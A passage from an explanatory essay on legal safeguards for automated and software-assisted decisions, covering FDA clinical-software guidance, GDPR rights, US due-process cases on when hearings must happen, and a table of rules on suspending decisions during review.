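This division is sensible, but it depends on the software's intended use, not on how busy the clinic is. A doctor with eight minutes per patient may be unable to review the basis of advice about cholesterol either. FDA has also relaxed its approach to software that gives one answer instead of a list of options. Under its 2026 guidance, it does not intend to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A list reminds the doctor that alternatives exist, so the doctor's own review matters more when there is no list.

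The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. A program that reads mammograms is therefore a medical device, no matter how much time the radiologist has to review each scan.

### Suspending a decision while someone reviews it

When the law requires a person to make the decision, as it does for dismissals in California and Italy, the review happens before any harm. A right to contest a decision usually applies after the decision is made. Article 22 of the GDPR lets a person demand human intervention but doesn't suspend the decision while they wait. The AI Act gives the power to stop a system to its overseer, so a rejected applicant can't use it.

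The GDPR contains a limited right to a pause. Under Article 18, a person who disputes the accuracy of their data can require an organisation to restrict its use of the data while it checks. For example, if someone disputes an unpaid debt wrongly listed in their credit file, the lender must generally stop using that entry during the check. There are exceptions, such as to protect another person's rights, and the article does not help someone who accepts the data but thinks the machine drew the wrong conclusion.

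US constitutional law has long addressed when reviews must happen. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer a hearing before it stops welfare payments, because a family might otherwise have nothing to live on while it waits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it decided that a hearing afterwards was enough for disability benefits, which don't depend on financial need. It told courts to do something close to calculating the value of information by weighing the person's interest, the risk of error, the probable value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government.

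Suppose a state plans to stop 100 families' payments of $500 a month, 10 of them by mistake, and hearings take two months. If it keeps paying everyone until the hearings end, it pays $90,000 to families who aren't entitled to it. If it stops at once, the 10 entitled families go without a total of $10,000 during that time. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if a missing dollar harms an entitled family more than nine times as much as an overpaid dollar harms the public. In Michigan's fraud system, nearly all the automated accusations were wrong, so waiting would have been worthwhile even if a dollar mattered much less to the family than to the state.

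Existing rules differ widely in what they do for people who are waiting:

| Decision | What happens during the review |
|---|---|
| A US state cuts someone's Medicaid, the health insurance for people on low incomes | Services continue if the person asks for a hearing before the cut takes effect, but the state may reclaim the cost if it wins |
| A US hospital discharges a Medicare patient | A patient who appeals in time can stay until noon on the day after the decision without paying for the extra days, apart from the usual charges |
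| A Medicare Advantage insurer stops paying for nursing-home care | Payment ends on the date in the notice unless an independent reviewer reverses the decision, so a patient who stays risks a bill |
| A German authority issues an order | An objection normally suspends the order, with exceptions such as taxes and urgent police measures |
| A platform in the EU suspends a driver's account | The platform has up to two weeks to answer a request for review, and the directive doesn't require it to restore the account meanwhile |

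After the same kind of mistake, a hospital patient can wait for the reviewer without running up a large bill, while a nursing-home patient may have to choose between leaving too early and risking the cost of staying.

Suspending a decision mainly helps people who would otherwise lose something they already have. Someone refused a loan or an operation still goes without it while the refusal is suspended, so a deadline for the decision is more useful to them. Since January 2026, US federal rules have required Medicare Advantage and Medicaid plans to answer most requests for advance approval of medical services, other than drugs, within seven days, or within 72 hours if the case is urgent.
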